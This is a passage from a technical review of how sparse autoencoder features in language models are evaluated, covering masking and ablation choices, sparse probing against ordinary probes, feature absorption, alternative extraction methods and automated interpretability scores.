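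The results may be compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding that 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important features failed to recur in another run, though the two seem to conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues sampled from about 1,600 unstable features, so a few dozen influential ones would make up a small share of most samples. Large samples would also tend to include several members of the same cancelling group, and removing a whole group does less damage than removing one member. Zeroing unstable features is usually harmless, but an evaluator can't assume that it always is.

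Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features often refer to spelling patterns, such as words that start with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing unstable features might therefore harm performance on tasks that depend on spelling more than the average next-token loss suggests.

The decoder directions of unstable features lie mostly in a smaller region of activation space, and the region found with one seed closely matches the region found with another, so these features are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, but a feature from the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it into features differently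 each time. If an evaluator keeps a few features from such a region and zeroes the rest, two equally good SAEs trained with different seeds may therefore get different scores.

Unstable features are more common in some SAE designs than others. In GPT-2, between 5% and 12% of a TopK SAE's features were unstable, depending on $k$, compared with 3% to 5% for JumpReLU and under 1% for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. More training reduced the share in TopK SAEs, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

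### Masking in attribution graphs

Masking greatly lowered a score in Li's study of attribution graphs, which show how features at one layer affect those at the next. Li trained SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M from six random seeds, then rebuilt the graph $A$ of one seed from the features of another. If $\hat{A}$ is the rebuilt graph, the score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert A - \hat{A} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert A \rVert^2} ,$$

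where the sums run over 1,024 positions in a text collection. This is the score that fell from 0.85 to 0.47, averaged over all 30 ordered pairs of seeds, when Li masked the second SAE's inactive features.

The squared size of the removed part accounts for 0.34 of the total fall of 0.38, or almost 90%, and the cross term accounts for 0.05 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The cross term is positive, so the removed part tended to point in the same direction as the existing error.

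The loss is so large because one SAE rarely has an exact copy of another's feature. At the earlier layer, the features that Li could match closely required a median of five features from the other seed. Some of the five may fall just below the TopK cutoff at a given position, and masking then removes their contribution. This explains why restoring the tenth of the masked features nearest the cutoff recovered most of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered only 11%.

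This score measures graphs rather than activations. Masking inactive features would not change a reconstruction, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how many points ClassifSAE lost. The drop does show that a masked score can be low even when the unmasked dictionary contains most of the necessary information.

The experiment is also a limited test of whether masking changes the ranking of methods. Li compared combinations of features with a simpler method that pairs each feature with at most one counterpart. Combinations scored higher both without masking (0.57 against 0.22) and with it (0.47 against 0.36). However, the unmasked comparison used the first seed's whole graph, while the masked one used only the part for its active features, so masking may not be why the lead was smaller.

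### Zero compared with mean ablation

Even when only one feature is ablated, setting it to zero can give different results from setting it to its average. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* defines both ablations as edits to the original activation that leave every other feature and the SAE error term unchanged. This separates the effect of the replacement value from the other effects of masking.

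A short calculation shows where the two differ. Let $z$ be the feature's value on a prompt and $g$ the rate at which the model's output changes as that value rises. For small changes, the average effects on the output are

$$\text{zero:}\quad -\mathbb{E}[zg] = -\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \text{Cov}(z,g), \qquad \text{mean:}\quad \mathbb{E}[(\bar{z} - z)g] = -\text{Cov}(z,g),$$

where $\bar{z} = \mathbb{E}[z]$ is the feature's average. Zeroing therefore has one extra term, which depends on the average value of the feature. If a feature has the value 2 on every prompt, mean ablation has no effect at all, while zeroing can have a large one. Zeroing shows whether the model needs the feature to be present, and mean ablation whether it uses differences in the feature between prompts.

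In the study's experiments, the covariance was larger than the extra term for a substantial share of the selected features. The formulas imply that both ablations move the average output in the same direction for those features, but by different amounts. For the other features, the two ablations can move it in opposite directions. The covariance tends to be the larger of the two when a feature fires rarely, so the choice of replacement probably has less influence on the sign of an ablation's effect for sparse features than for features that are active on most inputs.

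The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. In one example from the study, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing one feature raised this to 0.403. Zeroing the feature ranked first by a method based on observed activity barely changed the probability, although the edit was four times as large. The example shows why the squared error added by masking cannot by itself predict a change in recovery accuracy, but it was selected after the main analysis to illustrate this point, so it does not show how common such cases are.

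Li and Subramani's conclusions about circuits, by contrast, held under both zero and mean ablation. Across six tasks and five language models, zeroing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With a second method for finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

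Li and Subramani's design probably helps explain why the replacement value mattered so little. They compared one ablation with another, so any general damage from zeroing affected both sides and largely cancelled out. That damage doesn't cancel out in the comparison between ClassifSAE and ICA, because the evaluators zeroed features in only one of the methods. Li and Janson's results for GPT-2 also showed that rankings of individual components are less robust than broad conclusions. Neither Li and Subramani nor Li and Janson ablated SAE features.

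Zeroing a feature is also a larger change than partially reducing it. On five pairs of public TopK SAEs, Li found that zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, while reducing it to 90% of its value did so in only 19–25%. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in the next layer's code. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where values approach zero gradually instead of dropping out at a cutoff, such features accounted for only 5% of the change. An evaluator who zeroes features at one layer and reads the results from a TopK SAE at the next may therefore see abrupt changes caused partly by the second SAE's selection rule.

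### The missing experiment

Zeroing most likely lowered the recovery accuracy of both SAEs in Le Bail and colleagues' comparison, but its effect on the rankings is unknown. Some rankings would be hard to reverse. On BERT, recovery accuracy is 97.7% for ClassifSAE and 99.5% for ICA, so ClassifSAE could overtake ICA only if masking caused more than three quarters of ClassifSAE's errors. HI-Concept's flip rate on BERT is three times ClassifSAE's, and if masking inflates flip rates, the true gap is even wider.

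ClassifSAE's lead on Llama is less certain. Masking may have exaggerated its flip rate there, which is 17.6% compared with 7.3% for HI-Concept. The same may be true of the plain SAE's flip rate of 16.0%, especially as its recovery accuracy is the lowest of the five methods.

To determine how much masking changes the results, an evaluator would need to score the same 20 selected features under several masking rules, using the same SAEs and varying only how the other features are treated.

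| Treatment of the unselected features | What the recovery accuracy would measure |
|---|---|
| Keep their original values | How well the whole SAE preserves the answer |
| Set them to zero | The published test |
| Set them to their averages on the training sentences | How well the 20 features do when the others keep their usual combined contribution |
| Fix them at the constants that do the least harm | How well the 20 features do with the least misleading constant background |
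| Drop them and refit the decoder to the 20 | How much the values of the 20 features reveal, without relying on the original decoder |

The gap between the first two rows is the total loss from zeroing. Some of that loss comes from removing information that the unselected features contained, and some from making the reconstruction unnatural. The gap between the second row and the last three helps separate these effects, because the last three add no information about the particular sentence. For example, if the plain SAE's recovery accuracy on Llama rose from 88.9% to 97% when averages replaced the zeros, most of its errors would have come from the choice of zero. If accuracy stayed near 89% with averages, the best constants and a refitted decoder, but reached 97% with all features on, the 20 selected features would have been insufficient.

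Each masking rule also needs two baselines. The first selects no features, so the classifier gives the same answer to every sentence. On film reviews, where the two labels are equally common, that answer matches the original one about half the time. The second selects 20 random features that fire about as often as the chosen ones. If the random features score nearly the same as the chosen ones under a masking rule, the rule is not testing which features were selected.

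To measure flip rates, the evaluator would delete each concept once from the masked reconstruction and once from the original activation, and do the same for ICA, ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept. The evaluator should report both the conditional and the global rate for each, since the methods can rank differently on the two.

The experiment would take little compute by the standards of the field. It needs no new SAE training, and for Llama only the last block of the model has to run again, because the concepts come from the block before it. It would be worth repeating at an earlier layer, since Le Bail and colleagues found that ClassifSAE's recovery accuracy generally fell towards the start of the model. Scores with the unselected features left on would show whether the selected features were worse at those layers or whether zeroing the others did more harm.

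## Testing features against labelled concepts

To test whether features match concepts that people can name, an evaluator needs texts with known labels, such as a collection in which half the texts are in French. The standard test, sparse probing, measures how well a few features predict the labels. It avoids the masking problem because it trains a new classifier on those features instead of turning them back into an activation for the model to process.

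### How sparse probing works

1. The evaluator collects texts with and without the concept, and sets some aside for testing.
2. The language model processes each text, and the SAE encodes the activations as feature values.
3. The evaluator ranks the features by how much their average value differs between the two groups of training texts, and keeps the top $k$.
4. A linear classifier, called a probe, learns to predict the label from the values of those $k$ features.
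5. The evaluator scores the probe on the texts set aside.

The ranking in step 3 uses

$$\Delta_i = \left|\, \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{without}} \,\right| ,$$

where the two terms are the average values of feature $i$ over the training texts with and without the concept. The final score is usually accuracy or AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

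Because $\Delta_i$ depends on the size of the feature values, the ranking can favour a worse feature. Suppose a reliable feature has the value 1 on every French text, a patchy one has the value 20 on a tenth of the French texts, and both are zero elsewhere. The averages differ by 1 for the reliable feature and by 2 for the patchy one, so at $k = 1$ the evaluator keeps the feature that misses 90% of the French texts. This may be a minor problem in practice. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAE probes at Google DeepMind in 2025, they also tried selecting features with a penalised regression and got similar results.

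### One feature or five

A high score at $k = 1$ means that a single feature can predict whether the concept is present. Karvonen and colleagues also test $k = 2$ and $k = 5$, since a model may spread a concept over several features. But they focus on $k = 1$ because a one-to-one match is easiest for people to interpret.

Suppose an SAE has no feature for animals in general, only separate ones for dogs, cats and birds. Half the test texts mention an animal, and each of the three animals appears in a third of those. The best single feature then gives an accuracy of 67%, and the three together give 100%. An SAE that scores much higher at $k = 5$ than at $k = 1$ may therefore have split the concept.

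Even at $k = 1$, a high score does not show that the feature represents the concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while human texts were more likely to end in a space.

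Wrong labels can also make a good feature look bad, because its correct answers count as errors. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often fired on sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the original label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than either a 128-feature probe or an ordinary probe on the activations.

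### From five datasets to 113

SAEBench's version of the test uses five datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113, each with a yes-or-no label, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. The software package *SAE Probes Benchmark* (sae-probes) makes these datasets available as a stand-alone test for SAEs. It can also train ordinary probes on the same data as a baseline.

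SAEBench combines each feature's values across tokens, while Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token, so their probe can detect a concept only if the model has carried information about it to that token. For each dataset, they also try ten strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, and use the one that works best on examples held back from training. A strength that suits a dataset of 1,000 texts might not suit one of 50.

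Chanin used sae-probes on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features and measured 76.3% accuracy at $k = 1$ and 80.0% at $k = 5$, a gap much larger than the variation between repeat runs. The 113 datasets are less effective for distinguishing SAE architectures. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight architectures, using SAEs with 16,000 features that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. Newer architectures did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The strong probing results for Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench came from dictionaries four times as wide. A good score also doesn't prove that training succeeded, since Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs did not always beat near-random ones at one-feature probing.

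### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE features help when the only goal is to detect a concept. The obvious alternative is an ordinary probe, which learns directly from the whole activation. They expected probes trained on SAE features to do better when labels were scarce or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

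Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, and the baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers. To imitate a practitioner who cannot see the test data, they chose the method with the best score on separate validation data for each dataset, then recorded its test score. Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have let some win by luck. They repeated the selection with and without SAE probes among the candidates. If SAE probes are useful, including them should raise the average test score.

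With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues also reduced the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Under some conditions the procedure selected SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but including them never meaningfully raised the average. To simulate unreliable labels, they flipped up to half the training labels. This made the validation labels unreliable too, so they compared a 128-feature SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no average advantage for the SAE probe.

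SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example because they were in another language or named cartoon characters instead of historical figures. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase. The feature apparently responded to the English phrase rather than its meaning, and testing on English texts alone would not have shown this.

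Irrelevant features explained only a little of this weakness. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features in three of the probes by relevance, using written descriptions, and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than it had fallen when the data changed.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighted average over tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a LessWrong post about the project, describes a recurring pattern in which promising results for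 SAEs disappeared after a serious search for a stronger baseline.

These results are better evidence of how useful SAEs are than of how good their features are. An ordinary probe uses labels to find the best direction in the activation, whereas an SAE has to learn a suitable feature without information about which concept the evaluator will test. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

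### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards. Others quoted harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as repeating the text in capitals.

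An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on prompts from new sources. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes that used several features came close to the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected sparse probes to generalise better than the ordinary probe. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between these probes and the ordinary one.

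They suggest several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have helped. The SAE may also lack some of the necessary directions, or have learned the concepts imprecisely. It may also represent misleading cues just as well as genuine ones, so that limiting a probe to a few features does not make it favour the genuine cues.

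After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave research on SAEs a lower priority. It still considers them useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and they had helped in this project. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed such cues before training the final probes. This probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAE's value.

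### Separating two kinds of loss

An SAE probe can fail because the reconstruction has lost the concept, or because the information survives but is spread over too many features. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, separates these causes by training probes at successive stages. The stages are the original activation $x$, the full reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the complete code $z$, and finally the best five, two and one features. If $A$ is a probe's AUC and $z_{(5)}$ contains only the best five features, the total loss at $k = 5$ is

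$$A(x) - A(z_{(5)}) = \big[A(x) - A(\hat{x})\big] + \big[A(\hat{x}) - A(z)\big] + \big[A(z) - A(z_{(5)})\big] .$$

The difference $A(x) - A(\hat{x})$ is the loss from reconstruction, and $A(z) - A(z_{(5)})$ is the loss from using only five features. The remaining difference, $A(\hat{x}) - A(z)$, should not be much above zero, because the decoder is linear and every linear probe on the reconstruction therefore has an exact equivalent on the code. If the code scores clearly lower, its probe has probably overfitted, since the code has many more entries. If the AUCs were 0.95 for $x$, 0.94 for both $\hat{x}$ and $z$, and 0.80 for $z_{(5)}$, for instance, nearly all of the loss would come from using only five features.

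Smith and colleagues measured how much reconstruction lowered a probe's score in their harmful-request task. On familiar prompts, a probe on the original Gemma Scope SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the activation, but on prompts from the new sources it scored 0.048 lower. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this loss.

Deshpande used the stages to evaluate a new way of training SAEs, which adds a penalty when linear probes trained on the reconstruction would make different predictions from probes trained on the original activation. Two reconstructions with the same squared error can affect probes differently, for example if one loses information about a text's language and the other about its topic. On GPT-2 small, the penalty reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6–11.4% without increasing the squared error.

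The improvement did not extend to sparse probing. Deshpande compared two Pythia-160M SAEs, one trained with the penalty and one without, on the 113 datasets. Probes on the full reconstructions and the complete codes scored about the same for both SAEs, while five-feature probes scored 0.004 lower with the penalty. This small deficit may not hold in general, since only one pair of SAEs was compared, but the results provide no evidence that preserving information about concepts also concentrates it in a few features.

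### Feature absorption and the first-letter test

Feature absorption can stop a feature from firing on some examples of a concept it otherwise matches well. SAEBench tests for this using first letters, for which the labels are indisputable. An SAE may have a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the tokens that begin with S but not on an apparently arbitrary 5%. On those tokens a more specific feature, such as one for "snake", fires instead, as the "Lily" feature did in the small model trained on children's stories.

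To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues find the main features for each letter, then look for tokens on which those features fail to capture the letter fully and other features compensate. They check for compensation because the SAE might instead have lost the information about the letter. Their version of the test also counts partial absorption and cases in which several features compensate together.

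Such gaps barely lower sparse probing scores. On a test set in which half the tokens start with S, a feature that misses 5% of the S tokens and makes no other errors is 97.5% accurate. At $k = 5$, the probe can also use some of the specialised features and become more accurate still. But someone using the "starts with S" feature to find all S words would miss one in twenty, with no obvious pattern to the omissions. First letters are an unusually simple concept, and an SAE's absorption rate on them may differ from its rate on concepts such as sentiment or harmful intent.

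### Discovering concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that these apply only to using SAEs for probing, which starts from a concept someone has already named. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody specified in advance.

One study examined why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis about what readers respond to. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found them more helpful. In another study, a language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A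 "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further interventions confirmed this.

Gaps in a feature do less harm when researchers use it to find a concept than when they use it as a detector. Once the feature has suggested a concept, they can label texts for that concept without using the feature. A "starts with S" feature that misses some words would still suggest the right concept, but a detector built on it would keep missing those words.

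The distinction fits the published results reasonably well, but this does not show that SAEs are necessary for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe could expose the same punctuation cue and many of the same wrong labels, although they had first noticed both through SAE features. They think SAEs may still have an advantage, because an SAE can break a label down into several features, while an ordinary probe finds only one direction for it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge another objection, that the most important problems may involve concepts people can already name.

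An SAE with mediocre probing scores may therefore still be good for discovery. But the scores still matter, because an SAE is unlikely to reveal a concept that none of its features represents even roughly. A direct test would compare the hypotheses that different methods produce, as the headline study did.

### Comparisons with other extraction methods

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose an alternative to SAEs called ConCA. They show that, under certain assumptions, a language model's activation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts $c_1, \dots, c_n$ given the text $t$:

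$$x \approx M \begin{bmatrix} \log p(c_1 \mid t) \\ \vdots \\ \log p(c_n \mid t) \end{bmatrix} + b .$$

ConCA is designed to undo the mixing. Its encoder has no ReLU and is linear apart from a step, such as normalisation, that limits overfitting. Its feature values correspond to log-probabilities, and a log-probability of zero means the concept is certainly present. ConCA therefore encourages sparsity in an approximate exponential of the values, which corresponds to the probabilities, instead of in the values themselves.

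For their main test, Liu and colleagues used 27 counterfactual text pairs, each differing in a single concept. They trained a supervised linear classifier to estimate each concept's log-probability and measured how closely the extracted features correlated with the estimates. ConCA's correlations were about 0.70–0.80 across several Pythia, Gemma and Qwen models, compared with about 0.60–0.70 for three types of SAE.

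This test favours ConCA, because the target is the quantity that ConCA is designed to recover, and an SAE sets most of its feature values to zero. Suppose the target follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and an SAE feature equals the target whenever the target exceeds 1 and is zero otherwise. The feature then fires on 16% of inputs, and its correlation with the target is only 0.68, even though it is exact whenever it fires. Real data will differ, but part of ConCA's lead could come from SAEs setting most values to zero rather than from a failure to find the concepts.

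Probing results do not depend on ConCA's theory. Liu and colleagues trained probes on the 113 datasets, using 4 to 128 examples. ConCA often had a higher AUC than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. ConCA also did better on nearly all of the eight datasets with changed test texts. This result is more promising because SAE probes had done so poorly on those datasets.

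*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) compares extraction methods in the opposite direction, starting from a feature and searching for a description. It uses a small transformer trained on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. For each feature, a program searched for a simple rule that predicts when the feature fires, using information such as the diagnosis, the date, and the patient's age and other illnesses. The rule is scored on held-out patients with a form of Matthews correlation that gives strong firings more weight. The score is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for chance. The table shows each method's median score and the share of variance its reconstruction leaves unexplained.

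| Method | Median rule recovery | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates with a threshold | 0.751 | 0.809 |
| SAE | 0.699 | 0.002 |
| Principal components with a threshold | 0.636 | 0.786 |
| Learned dictionary, top-$k$ | 0.300 | 0.075 |
| Random directions, top-$k$ | 0.220 | 0.672 |

The raw coordinates are the entries of the model's activation, treated as active when they pass a threshold. Rules describe these coordinates better than they describe the SAE's features, but the coordinates leave 81% of the variance unexplained. A method can therefore produce features that are easy to describe and still lose most of the activation. The median score also depends on the mix of features, so a method that found mostly simple features would score well even if it missed the more complex ones. Among the SAE's features, those that mark a particular diagnosis had a median score of 1.00, while those that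 depend on the timing of other illnesses had a median of 0.32.

The results also depend on which labels are available. One SAE feature fires almost only on diagnoses of acid reflux, but it fires on just 31% of them. A probing test with the label "reflux" would count the other 69% as misses. Antal and colleagues found that the feature represents reflux in patients who also have a record of gastritis or duodenitis. This narrower rule predicts the feature's firing almost perfectly, with a score of 0.988.

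## Scoring whether features can be explained

A test with labelled concepts covers only the features that match a label, a small part of a dictionary with thousands of features. To score the rest, evaluators start from a feature and look for a description of when it fires, as Antal and colleagues did with their rules for diagnosis histories. When the features come from a language model, another language model usually writes the description. The resulting automated interpretability score is evidence for the third claim, that features match concepts people can name.

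### The automated procedure

Karvonen and colleagues use the following version in SAEBench. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the exact number of passages at each step.

1. The evaluator runs two million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and records where each feature fires.
2. For each of 1,000 features, the evaluator picks 15 passages in which it fires. Ten contain its strongest activations, and five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. Brackets mark the tokens where the feature is active.
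3. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what makes the feature fire.
4. The evaluator picks 14 new passages without brackets: two with very strong activations, two from the weighted draw and ten chosen at random from all the text.
5. A language model acting as judge reads the description and lists the passages in which it expects the feature to fire.
6. The feature's score is the share of the 14 passages that the judge classified correctly. The SAE's score is the average over features.

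This test is a form of *detection*, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their related *fuzzing* test marks some tokens in a text, and the judge uses the description to decide whether the feature is active on those tokens. Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as the older *simulation* test, in which the judge predicts the feature's value on every token and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

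### A worked example

Suppose a feature fires on passages about tennis, and the test set has 50 passages where it fires and 50 where it doesn't. If the judge recognises a share $t$ of the first group and correctly rejects a share $s$ of the second, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{t + s}{2}.$$

A judge that ignores the passages and answers "fires" with probability $r$ has $t = r$ and $s = 1 - r$, so its expected accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%, the chance level, for any $r$.

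Now compare an accurate description, "tennis", with one that is too broad, "sport". The numbers are invented.

| Description | Firing passages recognised | Random passages rejected | Accuracy | Passages on other sports rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tennis" | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 98% | 47 of 50 | 95% |
| "sport" | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 98% | 0 of 50 | 50% |

The two descriptions score equally well when the non-firing passages are random, because few random passages are about sport. Only passages about other sports can show that the second description is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses this harder comparison in a test where human annotators see two texts with similar meanings and must pick the one on which the feature fires.

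The chance level also depends on the mix of passages, which differs between studies.

| Study | Firing passages | Random passages | Accuracy if the judge always answers "doesn't fire" | Accuracy if it always answers "fires" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | 4 | 10 | 71% | 29% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 12 | 2 | 14% | 86% |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |

A score of 0.75 is therefore barely above what a judge would get in SAEBench by always giving the same answer, but well above chance on a balanced test. Gerasimov and colleagues ran SAEBench's software with a different mix of examples and a different judge, so even scores from the same software may not be comparable.

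### Other choices that change the score

A feature's description depends on how strongly the feature fires in the passages used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out non-firing text, but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on samples from the whole range covered more of the feature's behaviour, but were sometimes too vague to be useful. An evaluator who tests only on the strongest activations won't notice when a description misses the weaker ones. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) avoids this problem by drawing its 50 firing passages from ten levels of activation strength.

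The choice of language model matters more in some roles than in others. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, using a smaller model as the judge led to lower scores. Larger models wrote better descriptions up to a point, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored only slightly higher than Llama 3.1 70B's.

A single feature's score is imprecise when it is based on few passages. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a score based on 14 passages has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 14}$, or about 11 percentage points. With 200 passages, the standard error is about 3 points. Averaging over 1,000 features removes most of this error from the SAE's overall score.

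Features that rarely or never fire can't be scored in the usual way, and leaving them out can make an SAE look better than it is. An SAE with half its features dead can have the same average score as one with no dead features. Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens through an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma-2-9B, in blocks of 256 tokens, and 15% of the features never fired. The share fell to 5% with blocks of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and to 1% with short blocks of text closer to the training data. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also discards features that have no activations left once the strongest ones are set aside, because there are no weaker examples to sample. Evaluators should therefore report how many features they excluded and why.

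Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of such choices in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B repeatedly, changing the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions or the wording of the descriptions. For each change they computed the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} ,$$

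which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For detection, rewording the descriptions gave an ICC of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus, so the wording hardly mattered. Drawing new passages gave only 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as chance would predict.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that SAE architecture accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any of their four metrics. That maximum was for detection on Apertus, where the choice of text collection accounted for 50%. Some of the text collection's effect may be genuine, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. A low intraclass correlation (ICC) can also mean that the features differ little in how easy they are to explain. Scores averaged over features were much steadier,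 with detection on Pythia ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. The procedure is therefore better suited to comparing whole SAEs under identical conditions than to identifying the most interpretable features. The researchers recommend repeating the evaluation with new draws before attributing any difference to architecture.

A feature with a low score can still have a simple explanation. Paulo and colleagues found one that scored only 0.6 on detection because no simple description covered the texts in which it fired. But its effect on the output was easy to describe, since activating it made the model produce words about reputation.

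### Scoring without written descriptions

A feature may also score low because the language model described it poorly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature whose three strongest examples all contain the word fragment "lat". Although the pattern was simple, the language model described the feature as responding to nouns and adjectives in various contexts.

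Paulo and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, remove this source of error in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. In their main test, intruder detection, the judge sees four passages in which the feature fires at similar strengths and one in which it doesn't fire, and has to find the odd one out. Markers show the active tokens in the first four and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20%.

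Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from four SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They averaged 65% accuracy, and 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. They then compared other methods with these human results.

| Method | Correlation with human accuracy on intruder detection |
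|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Example embedding needs less compute. It uses a small text-embedding model to test whether passages on which a feature fires resemble each other more than they resemble passages on which it doesn't. The comparison favours intruder detection, because the human raters and the language model did the same task. The raters had also designed the test, and they did only 10 to 20 five-passage rounds per feature. The result still supports using a language model in place of a person for this task, provided the model is capable enough. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, was right only 27% of the time, and its correlation with human accuracy was 0.64.

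Because the test marks the active tokens, it probably favours features that respond to one word. If the marked word is "small" in four passages and an unrelated word in the fifth, the intruder is obvious. A feature for sarcasm would be harder to recognise from a few marked words, even if it responded to sarcasm just as consistently.

### ConceptSim and SentenceSim

Le Bail and colleagues also avoid written descriptions, but use no judge at all. Their ConceptSim score measures how similar in meaning the sentences that activate a concept are. A clustering step first splits the test sentences into those with high and low values of the concept, because very small values may be noise. A small sentence-embedding model then turns each high-value sentence $s_i$ into a vector $e(s_i)$. If concept $j$ has $N_j$ such sentences, its score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

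$$\text{ConceptSim}(j) = \frac{1}{\binom{N_j}{2}} \sum_{i < i'} \frac{e(s_i) \cdot e(s_{i'})}{\lVert e(s_i) \rVert\, \lVert e(s_{i'}) \rVert} .$$

A method's overall score weights each concept by its number of sentence pairs, so that concepts active on only a few similar sentences don't inflate the result. This gives common concepts a very large influence. A concept active on 1,000 sentences has 499,500 pairs, about 100 times as many as a concept active on 100 sentences.

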